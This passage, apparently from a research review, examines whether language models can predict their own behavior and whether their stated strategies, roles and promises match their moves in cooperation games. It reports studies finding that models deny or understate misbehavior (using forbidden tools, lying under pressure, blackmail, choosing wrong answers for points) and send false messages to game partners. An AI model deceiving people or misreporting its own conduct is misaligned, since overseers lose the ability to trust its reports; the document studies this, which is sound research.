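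Problem-solving can't easily explain how most models play the dictator game, which is the easiest of these games to solve, because they don't give the selfish answer. They may instead be repeating the textbook finding that people in experiments often share. Problem-solving also can't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating after extended thinking, or why Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round. Affonso attributes such differences to how each company trains its models, which is plausible, although the study has no data on training. If this is right, training can influence whether models make sacrifices as well as what they say, at least when they sacrifice only points.

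Both explanations could be partly true, and the existing studies can't distinguish them well. A better test would give the base and trained versions of one model the same altruism questionnaire and a choice in which being generous means giving something up. It would present that choice once as a game with listed payoffs and once as an ordinary task. If training raised only the questionnaire score, this would favor Andric's explanation. If training also made the model more generous in the ordinary task but not in the game, the problem would be that the model treats games as exercises.

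## Whether models can predict their own behavior

A model can predict its own behavior accurately without having self-knowledge. A model that predicts it won't help build a bomb is probably right, but anyone could make the same prediction about a chatbot. To show that a model has self-knowledge, we have to compare its predictions with predictions made without consulting it.

### The case for privileged access

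In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with other models' predictions of it. They gave a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence to complete, and recorded its reply. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to predict a property of its reply to that prompt, such as the second character or whether it would favor the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

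At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrow task) with 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. These are the accuracies on kinds of prompts that did not appear in the training:

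| | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior more accurately than the other model predicted it. This was true for Llama even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving at about 35 percent.

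In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. Its self-predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time, even though the new training included no questions about the model's own behavior. The researchers conclude that models have "privileged access" to some facts about themselves. They suggest that a model internally works out what it would reply and then identifies the property it was asked about.

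*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) disputes this kind of inference. Two models trained on different data may each predict itself better than the other does simply because they differ, without introspecting. For example, a model might guess the second character of its reply by starting to complete the sentence, as it would with any sentence. Even if it used the same method to predict another model's replies, it would be most accurate about its own. Whether this counts as introspection depends partly on the definition, but it isn't knowledge of a general tendency.

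The limits of the result matter more for cooperation than this dispute does. The models did no better than simple guessing when predicting properties of their longer replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. They were also no better than other models at predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would give in to pushback with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5 percent accuracy. Training on self-prediction also didn't clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves, which was the test most like a game.

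*Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) looked at tendencies instead of single replies. According to the summary in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, models were fine-tuned to behave in specific ways, such as writing insecure code, and could then describe what they did ("The code I write is insecure"). This kind of self-description is closer to what we would want from a model that describes itself as cooperative. But a tendency that researchers have trained into a model is probably stronger and more uniform than its ordinary tendency to cooperate, so a model might be able to report the trained tendency but not the ordinary one.

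Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, also found some evidence of a self-advantage without special training. They had models predict details such as the fifth word of their reply, or which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions also matched its choices after reasoning more closely than its immediate answers did, so it wasn't just reporting its first reaction.

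Naphade and colleagues suggest that a learned link between a prompt and a reply may be enough for a model to answer questions about the reply. They trained Qwen3 8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. The model could then name the word it would begin with, although this training had included no questions like that.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal processing and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best settings. This is evidence that what a model says about itself can depend on its internal state, but Lindsey calls this introspective ability "highly unreliable". Detecting a temporary state is also a different task from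 predicting how often the model would contribute to a public goods game.

### A test with controls

Blandfort and Pawar ask directly about tendencies. They use nine behavioral evaluations, none of which is a cooperation game. They test nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which gives 12 model entries. Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the school subjects in the sycophancy test, and the correlations below measure how closely models' predictions track their behavior across those conditions.

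They fixed their main claims and methods before scoring the final set of conditions. Of 13 specified outcomes, nine held exactly and one partly. These are the main averages:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| **Description of the situation** | |
| Model's answer about itself | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| **Record of the model's behavior in other conditions** | |
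| Model's answer about itself | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer about it | 0.28 |
| **Exact test questions** | |
| Model's answer about itself | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| **No questions to any model** | |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Models predict their behavior much better when they see the exact questions, but their predictions aren't specific to themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general", the predictions were about as good. The general question did better by an average of 0.03 (95 percent interval, -0.03 to 0.10).

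Models' answers about themselves fit their own behavior only slightly better than other models' behavior, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25. Their answers about AI in general showed a similarly small advantage. These results count against the possibility that the two questions do equally well because models have excellent self-knowledge and answer the general question by imagining what they would do themselves. If that were the reason, both sets of answers should fit a model's own behavior much better than other models' behavior.

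The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. Averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, so we would expect the average to predict a model's behavior better than the model's own answer, even if each model knew a little about itself. Comparing 0.27 with 0.25 is fairer because both figures use one model's answers at a time.

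If a model had privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behavior from its past record better than an outsider could. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, predicted the models better from their records than they predicted themselves. Sonnet 4 might just be a better analyst, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read each other's records. On average, models predicted behavior no better from their own record than from another model's.

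The last row of the table is for a different purpose. Blandfort and Pawar don't expect self-predictions to beat other models' measured behavior, which is expensive information that a model doesn't have. They use it to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself:

share specific to the model = 1 − (correlation with other models' behavior / ceiling)²

The ceiling is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the random noise in the measured rates. If other models' behavior has a correlation of 0.6 with a model's behavior and the ceiling is 0.9, the share of predictable variation that other models' behavior doesn't explain is 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or about 0.56. This share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions. Models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so a model can hardly show self-knowledge there. The share was about 0.97 for breaking an airline's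 rules, where models differ much more.

Self-predictions contain a little information that other models' behavior doesn't. After controlling for that behavior, predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's own behavior (interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could be self-knowledge, but careful reading of the questions could also give a model general information that the other models' average lacks.

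### What the averages hide

The results vary a lot between evaluations. These are the correlations when the model sees the exact questions, next to the correlation for other models' measured behavior:

| What the evaluation measures | About itself | About AI in general | Other models' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias by age, race or gender | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Use of a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
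| Accuracy on exam questions | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Giving in to pushback | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Picking a wrong answer for more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing the customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

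In the two airline evaluations, a model's answers about itself correlated with its behavior more strongly than its answers about AI in general, by 0.20. These are also among the evaluations where models differ most, which makes self-knowledge easier to detect. But each correlation uses only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of what could be a long interaction. The evidence for self-knowledge is therefore weak, but it is a reason to test more behaviors on which models differ.

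The opposite result for forbidden tools has a lot to do with denial. Given only a description of the situation, all the models predicted that they would use the forbidden tool 0 percent of the time in every condition. Constant predictions count as a correlation of zero, so the average of 0.04 for descriptions reflects both failure to predict misbehavior and refusal to admit it. Models did better when they only had to say in which of two situations they were more likely to misbehave (0.22). Denial doesn't explain the whole result, though. Asking about the model itself and asking about AI in general do almost equally well when we leave out the forbidden tools and average the other eight rows.

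Some of the denials were also true. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the final conditions, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. A prediction of 0 percent was correct for them, but a correlation can't reflect that accuracy because their behavior didn't vary. Blandfort and Pawar leave these cases out, which is the only sensible option for measuring how well predictions track behavior. As a result, the study provides little evidence on whether we can believe a well-behaved model when it says it will behave well.

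### A flattering bias

Models predict different behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, and the difference is mostly flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they specified in advance.

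Models can greatly understate how often they will misbehave. Among models whose behavior varied enough to score, those that denied they would use forbidden tools used them about 42 percent of the time. Explaining exactly what the test measured made some denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose a wrong answer for extra points 75 percent of the time, but this fell to 0 percent once the description spelled out the behavior.

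Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI in general because it removes much of this bias. This is reasonable advice for avoiding false reassurance, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate overall. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions were off by an average of 23 percentage points for themselves and 24 for AI in general. Answers about AI in general also sometimes err in the other direction. When models saw only a description, these answers overstated how often models would pick wrong answers to earn points by 31 percentage points, while models' answers about themselves were only 2 percentage points too low.

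The level of a model's self-report also contains little information about that particular model. In an earlier round of testing, a model's own self-report was too low by almost exactly the same amount as the average of other models' self-reports. Self-predictions are therefore of little use for choosing a cooperative model.

### Larger models and training on self-prediction

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that more capable models are better at predicting their own behavior. They compared six small and medium-sized models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on four evaluations. With only a description, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was just 0.02 higher for the larger models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which doesn't rule out a modest improvement. With the exact questions, the correlation was 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the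 smaller ones, but asking the larger models about AI in general predicted their behavior equally well. Reasoning helped two of the three larger models predict themselves, but it also improved their answers about AI in general, so it seems to have made them better at predicting AI assistants, including themselves.

The other remedy is to train models to predict their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' method with four models and found large gains in accuracy at predicting single replies. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models' self-reports also changed little, so a model's ability to predict its next reply appears to be separate from its ability to describe how it tends to behave.

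They also trained models to predict how often they would answer yes to a given kind of question. They tested this on each model's tendency to say yes regardless of what the question asks, which they estimate by comparing questions where "yes" indicates a behavior with questions where "no" does. The table shows the correlation between each model's prediction and its own tendency, across 40 categories of question left out of the training:

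| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 |

Surprisingly, three of the four models predicted this tendency moderately or very well before any training. Blandfort and Pawar chose it because it barely correlates between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants shouldn't predict it well. This result looks more like self-knowledge than anything in the main study, although we would need the same controls to be sure. The models saw example questions, so they may again have been working out their answers to those questions.

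Training also changes the behavior that the model predicts. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a trained model therefore partly describes how it behaved before training, and that training works better when it changes behavior less. The second claim has weak support. DeepSeek's behavior changed least of the four models, but DeepSeek had the lowest correlation after training. Llama's behavior changed most, and Llama had the second-highest correlation.

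The gains mostly didn't transfer to other kinds of behavior. Self-reports about demographic bias improved in all four models, but partly because some models' behavior became more typical and so easier to predict. After subtracting that part, the gain was between 0.07 and 0.29. Self-reports about sycophancy and exam accuracy didn't improve consistently.

Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is a hypothesis. They suggest that when a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about its next reply, so training only has to teach it to read that information out. But a single pass through the network doesn't represent how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations, so training can at best teach it to associate a certain kind of question with a certain number.

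If this is right, a model may be able to predict its move in a one-round prisoner's dilemma when the whole game is in the prompt. Predicting how often it would cooperate over ten rounds with an unknown partner should be much harder, since each move depends on what the partner has done. We usually want the multi-round prediction, because running a single round is as easy as asking the model to predict its move.

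### Studies in which preferences predict behavior

Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which models' stated preferences or values do predict behavior in particular settings: Slama and colleagues' *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), Hua and colleagues' *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility engineering* (2025), Ren and colleagues' *AI Wellbeing* (2026), and the paper by Chiu and colleagues on dilemmas about sick children. According to Blandfort and Pawar, none of the five compares the model's statements with a prediction made without consulting the model, as their controls require.

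The findings may still be right without this control. If a model says it prefers one kind of task and then works harder at it, its statement was useful to whoever asked. But if most assistants have the same preference, we could have made the same prediction from another assistant's answer. Chiu and colleagues' paper also provides mixed support at best, since two models' stated rankings of values had no detectable relation to their choices.

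*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes on subjects such as animals and public policy. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent, which is strong evidence that the models choose consistently. But predicting answers from other answers to the same kind of question is much easier than predicting what a model will do when given a task.

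### Forecasts of moves in games

The obvious experiment is to ask a model how often it will cooperate in a game and then have it play. Surprisingly few studies do this, though many have models play games and many have models describe themselves.

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) comes fairly close to testing whether models can predict their own behavior. The researchers estimated how much each model implicitly expects people to return in a trust game, using a chain of prompts in which the model's earlier answers shape the later ones. They then had the model play the partner who returns money. Its expectations about others predicted its own returns more accurately than expectations based on human experiments or an assumption that all amounts are equally likely.

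In this study, the model never forecasts its own behavior. The study compares each model's expectations with human data, but not with another model's expectations. By Blandfort and Pawar's standard, it therefore doesn't show whether the expectations are specific to the model or whether language models have similar expectations and return similar amounts.

Another approach is to infer a model's preferences from simple choices and use them to predict its moves. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with 15 standard tests of preferences, such as those about inequality and other people's payoffs. They gave the language models 24 personas and had them play three social dilemmas, including a public goods game. The preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict the moves,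 although behavioral models fitted to one game had some success predicting moves in the others.

Abels and colleagues point out that a player's move depends on more than its preferences. A player may cooperate because it cares about the others, because it expects them to return the favor, or because it has misjudged them. This gives self-predictions an advantage in principle, because a model can take its expectations about the other players into account when it predicts its own move.

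The private plans in Shi and colleagues' study are real forecasts of moves, but each model stated its plan just before moving, so the plan may have influenced the move. Putting the forecast and the game in separate conversations would prevent this.

Such a test would also need to ask the question about AI agents in general and collect forecasts from other models. Games would suit this test because models differ so much in how often they cooperate that a generic answer would often be badly wrong. The researchers would have to word the questions carefully, though, because if models deny misconduct more firmly when a question spells it out, they may also predict less defection when the question calls it "betrayal" than when it calls it "option J".

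## Described strategies compared with moves in repeated games

A described strategy is easier to check than a forecast of how often a model will cooperate, because it specifies a move for every situation. If a model's stated strategy is tit-for-tat, it should cooperate in the first round and then copy its partner's last move. Any other move shows that the description is wrong and in which situation.

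### Writing a strategy as four numbers

A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes. With C for cooperating, D for defecting and the player's own move written first, these are CC, CD, DC and DD. CD means that the player cooperated and its partner defected. A simple strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round:

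| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these except "always defect" open by cooperating. Tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's move, the second letter. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Forgiver defects only when its partner has just exploited it.

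Suppose a model's stated strategy is tit-for-tat, but it cooperates at rates of 0.98, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.02 after CC, CD, DC and DD (these numbers are invented). Three of the four rates roughly match tit-for-tat, since the model maintains cooperation and punishes defection. But after DC, tit-for-tat always cooperates, and this model does so only 30 percent of the time, which makes its strategy closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. If its partner defects once and cooperates from then on, tit-for-tat retaliates for one round. This model keeps defecting for 3.3 rounds on average (1/0.30) and earns 5 points in each of them at its partner's expense.

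An overall score would hide this. If the last round was CC in 90 of 100 cases, CD in four, DC in three and DD in three, the model would make the tit-for-tat move about 96 percent of the time. Studies need to report the four rates separately, with enough data for each. If a model returns to cooperation in 3 of 10 chances, the 95 percent interval for its true rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

The partner also has to behave in a way that tells the strategies apart. Against a partner that always cooperates, a player that always cooperates makes the same moves as one that uses tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver or win-stay, lose-shift. The partner never defects, so CD and DD can't occur, and a thousand rounds provide no more information about how the player responds to defection than one round does. A partner that always defects separates tit-for-tat from always cooperating, but not from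 grim trigger, because DC never occurs. To separate those two, the partner has to defect and then return to cooperation.

### Asking for each response directly

Instead of waiting for rare outcomes, researchers can describe each outcome to a model and ask for its next move. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, did this 50 times per outcome. Their prompt used the standard payoffs, called the moves L and R, and told the models to answer with one letter and no explanation. These are the cooperation rates for four of the models:

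| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

Claude played Forgiver and GPT-4o played grim trigger. Gemini's play resembled win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama's resembled a generous tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives a defection. GPT-5 was between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift, which differ only after DC, where it cooperated 27 times out of 50. None of the five played plain tit-for-tat, the most famous strategy for this game.

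The models then played each other in games of ten rounds, and nearly all of these differences disappeared. When the prompt gave the game's length as at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it gave the length as exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. The models therefore never had to respond to a defection, and an observer would have concluded that all five play almost the same strategy.

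Pal and colleagues recorded the models' moves but didn't ask them to describe their strategies, so the data can't show whether descriptions and moves match. They do show how detailed an accurate description would have to be. When the prompt included the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected even after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it the round before that, so the four rates for Claude are only part of its rule. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger when the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round, even if this was only 1 percent. A description of Llama's strategy could therefore be correct for one prompt and wrong for another that differs by one sentence.

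### Strategies that models write

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* has the other half, strategies that models wrote themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies for each of three assigned attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. GPT-4o turned all of them into code, and the researchers checked whether the coded strategies behaved as their labels suggested. The rows below show how often GPT-4o's strategies cooperated with each kind of opponent:

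| Assigned attitude | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

The aggressive strategies clearly fit their label, but the cooperative and neutral ones were nearly indistinguishable. The neutral strategies cooperated slightly more with aggressive opponents than the cooperative ones did. Claude's strategies showed the same overall pattern. The paper suggests that the models either can't tell the two attitudes apart in this game or are biased toward cooperation even when asked to be neutral. Alternatively, the models may have written what the literature recommends for a long game, which is to cooperate first and then reciprocate, and this advice may suit both labels.

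Some matches also included errors, with a 10 percent chance that a player's move would flip. Claude's cooperative strategies earned an average of 2.99 points per round against each other without errors and 2.07 with them. The researchers infer from the lower score that about half of the rounds in matches with errors ended in mutual defection. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell only to 2.62. The label "cooperative" was therefore accurate for Claude's strategies only in matches without errors. Like a match against a partner that always cooperates, an error-free match between two cooperative strategies doesn't show how they respond to defection.

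The models that wrote these strategies never played the games themselves, but the two studies together come close to showing whether GPT-4o follows its own strategy. The cooperative and neutral strategies in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* mostly opened with cooperation and then broadly followed tit-for-tat, which returns to cooperation after DC (a round in which the player defected and its opponent cooperated). When Pal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its move after DC, it defected 50 times out of 50, so it seems to play less forgivingly than the strategies it writes.

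This comparison is at most suggestive, because the two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of GPT-4o. Writing a strategy also gives a model room to reason, which a one-letter answer does not, so GPT-4o might have returned to cooperation if it could have reasoned before moving. To test this properly, researchers could ask a model to describe its strategy for the exact game in Pal and colleagues' prompt, then ask for its moves in separate conversations. With 50 trials for the opening move and 50 for each of the four outcomes, this would take only 250 short answers per model.

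### The reasons models give for their moves

Models can also explain each move as they play. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, mostly against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt included an instruction to maximize total score and the probability that the match would end after each round. The models wrote a short reason before each of their nearly 32,000 moves.

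In the tournament where this probability was 10 percent, the two more advanced models cooperated at these rates:

| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |

These rates are close to those of the invented model that claimed to play tit-for-tat. Both models maintained cooperation and punished defection, but usually kept defecting after their partner cooperated. However, the rates are averages over all opponents, so a model that forgives some opponents and exploits others could have the same average as one that forgives everybody a third of the time.

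The two models' rates also changed in opposite directions as the expected length of the match fell. When the chance of ending was raised to 25 percent, GPT-4o mini's rate after DC rose to 56 percent, while Gemini's fell to 13 percent. When the chance of ending was 75 percent, Gemini cooperated in 2 percent of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96 percent.

Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models code about 3,200 of the reasons by whether they mentioned the game's length and whether they mentioned the opponent's likely strategy. Gemini mentioned the length more often than the OpenAI models did, which fits its greater sensitivity to game length. The size of the difference is less clear, because the paper gives 94 and 76 percent, but its own breakdown by tournament works out to about 70 and 58 percent. The two coding models also applied different standards for what counts as thinking about an opponent.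 One counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's type, while the other counted any response to the opponent's past moves.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' stated reasons drive their moves. A model writes its reason first, so the reason can influence the move that follows. What a model mentions in its reasons is also related to whether it cooperates. In the tournament that kept reintroducing a random player, Gemini cooperated in 93 percent of the sampled moves where its reason mentioned the game's length, and in 14 percent of the 22 where it didn't. But a partner's past moves could produce this relation by affecting both the reason and the move. Gemini may have written less about the future when its partner had been defecting.

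Payne and Alloui-Cros's more interesting evidence comes from the models' mistakes. In the tournament where each match had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini once opened by cooperating because it expected the match to last four rounds rather than the true average of 1.33. In another match, an OpenAI model cooperated after claiming that both players had always done so, although its opponent had just defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros think that both models would probably have defected if they had reasoned correctly. This is plausible, but a model already inclined to cooperate could make the same mistakes while justifying its choice. A more informative test would be to edit the model's stated reason, for example by correcting the expected number of rounds, and see whether its move changes.

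Gemini's mistaken reason also named tit-for-tat and defined it correctly, so it looks like a described strategy. It's hard to check whether the model followed it, because the match probably ended within a round or two. The prompts also included the history of moves but apparently not the earlier reasons, so a model that wrote down a plan in round 1 couldn't read it in round 2. Most of the reasons concern a single move, so they are more like the private plans that models state before an announcement than like a rule for a whole game.

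In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) compared how cooperative models sounded in their reasoning with how much they contributed. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B, in a public goods game. The game lasted 20 rounds, each player received 10 points per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Before contributing, each model explained its reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the explanation from 0 (uncooperative) to 1 (cooperative).

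Only 5 of the 72 correlations between tone and contributions were negative, so models usually contributed more in rounds where they sounded more cooperative. But Long and Teplica had lost the individual tone ratings and could only correlate each round's averages across many games. Such a correlation can be high just because tone and contributions both decline as the game goes on. Within a round, the games where models sounded most cooperative might not be the games where they contributed most. The models may also have mentioned the amount they planned to give, in which case the tone rating partly measures the contribution itself. Long and Teplica sensibly put little weight on this result.

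### Playing an assigned role

In another kind of experiment, researchers give the model a self-description, using words like "altruistic" or "selfish", and check whether its moves match.

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested this with three versions of GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. They gave it 15 short role descriptions, such as "You are a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain", in five groups. The model then played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma against four programmed partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, starting with either cooperation or defection. These are the averages:

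| Role | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Giving in dictator game (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 62% | 0.38 |
| Control | 56% | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 41% | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 34% | 0.03 |

The order is what we would expect, and the roles made a large difference in the dictator game. Even a selfish player can gain by cooperating early in a repeated game, so the 41 percent cooperation rate for selfish roles in the prisoner's dilemma is not necessarily a failure to follow the role. The dictator game is a clearer test of selfishness because it has only one round. It tests the altruistic roles less clearly, because the prompt also said that the goal was to earn money for oneself.

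Phelps and Russell also predicted how each role would respond to different partners, but these predictions were less accurate. They expected altruistic players always to cooperate and selfish players always to defect, whatever their partner did. In the two older versions of GPT-3.5, both roles cooperated more with cooperative partners. In the newest version, altruistic players cooperated at least 75 percent of the time with every partner, and selfish players' cooperation no longer clearly depended on the partner. Phelps and Russell expected cooperative players to behave roughly like tit-for-tat, but these players cooperated about as much with a partner that always defected as with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting. The roles therefore shifted the average amount of cooperation more reliably than they produced a particular strategy.

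Newer models follow such instructions more closely. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Be a saint" to their prompt, four of the five models cooperated whatever had happened in the last round, and Llama played Forgiver. When they added "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five always defected, except that GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in the first round. Even the milder "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always. Many experiments, including CoopEval by Tewolde and colleagues, use a sentence like this as a neutral statement of the rules, so some of the selfish play in their results may come from models following that instruction.

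This seems to conflict with the studies in which personas changed questionnaire answers much more than behavior. The results probably differ because "Exploit the other agent" almost specifies the move, while an agreeable persona is much vaguer.

The effect of an assigned attitude can also depend on how the partner is described. Long and Teplica told models either to prioritize collective welfare or to maximize their own payoff, and described the other player either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. With selfish instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed 3.0 to 3.9 more of its 10 points per round when it was told it was playing against itself. This could be consistent with its instructions, because a selfish player that expects its partner to make the same choice does better when both contribute everything (16 points each) than when both contribute nothing (10 points each).

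That explanation doesn't work for the opposite instruction, under which GPT-4o and Qwen3 contributed about 2 to 3 points less when they were told they were playing against themselves. Neither effect was robust. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons and repeating the partner's identity every round, none of the average differences exceeded 1.3 points. In games between four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction, the copies contributed more when they were told who they were playing with.

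## Promises and the actions that follow them

A model that calls itself generous on a questionnaire and then keeps everything in a dictator game may be honestly mistaken about itself, which is quite likely given how poorly models predict their own behavior. A broken promise is harder to excuse as a mistake, because a player usually knows what it is about to do when it announces its move. Other players may also act on the announcement.

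But a broken promise isn't always a lie. Suppose a player in a public goods game announces that it will contribute its points. Whether it deceived anyone depends on what it privately planned:

| Private plan | Announcement | Move | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Contribute | Keep | Planned deception |
| Contribute | Contribute | Keep | Change of mind or mistaken self-prediction |
| Keep | Contribute | Contribute | Planned deception, not carried out |

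The first two rows look the same to anyone who sees only the announcement and the move, although they call for different precautions. Reading a model's private reasoning could reveal a planned deception in advance, but it would give no warning about a model that sincerely intends to contribute and later doesn't.

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) avoid the question of intent by borrowing a definition of deception from research on animal signals. They count a message as deceptive if it contradicts information available to the model and the model could benefit from misleading the recipient. By this definition, a model that overstates its altruism in a questionnaire isn't deceptive if it has no information about how it behaves.

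### False messages in two-player games

Taylor and Bergen registered their hypotheses before collecting data on eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. In each game, the model first chose option A or B, then sent the other player a message in its own words. The other player chose last. The prompts didn't mention deception, and a trial counted as deceptive if the message named the option that the model hadn't chosen.

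The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both choose A, but B is safer. A third game paid nothing whatever the players did. The researchers also tried two changes to Matching Pennies. In one, the other player had already chosen, so the message came too late to influence it. In the other, the prompt included a reminder that lying is morally wrong. These are the shares of 144 trials with a false message, for the five models that lied most:

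| Model | Matching Pennies | Stag hunt | No payoffs | Message too late | Moral reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 42% | 22% | 17% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Claude Opus | 22% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

All five models lied much less when lying couldn't help them, so the false messages weren't just random errors. The model had already moved when it wrote the message, so these were false reports rather than broken promises, and they can't easily be explained as wrong predictions of its own move.

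Lying in Matching Pennies is weak evidence about cooperation, because one player's win is always the other's loss. A player who honestly announces its move loses to an opponent who believes it, so a selfish player with a trusting opponent would lie every time. Even Llama 3 70B was fairly honest by that standard.

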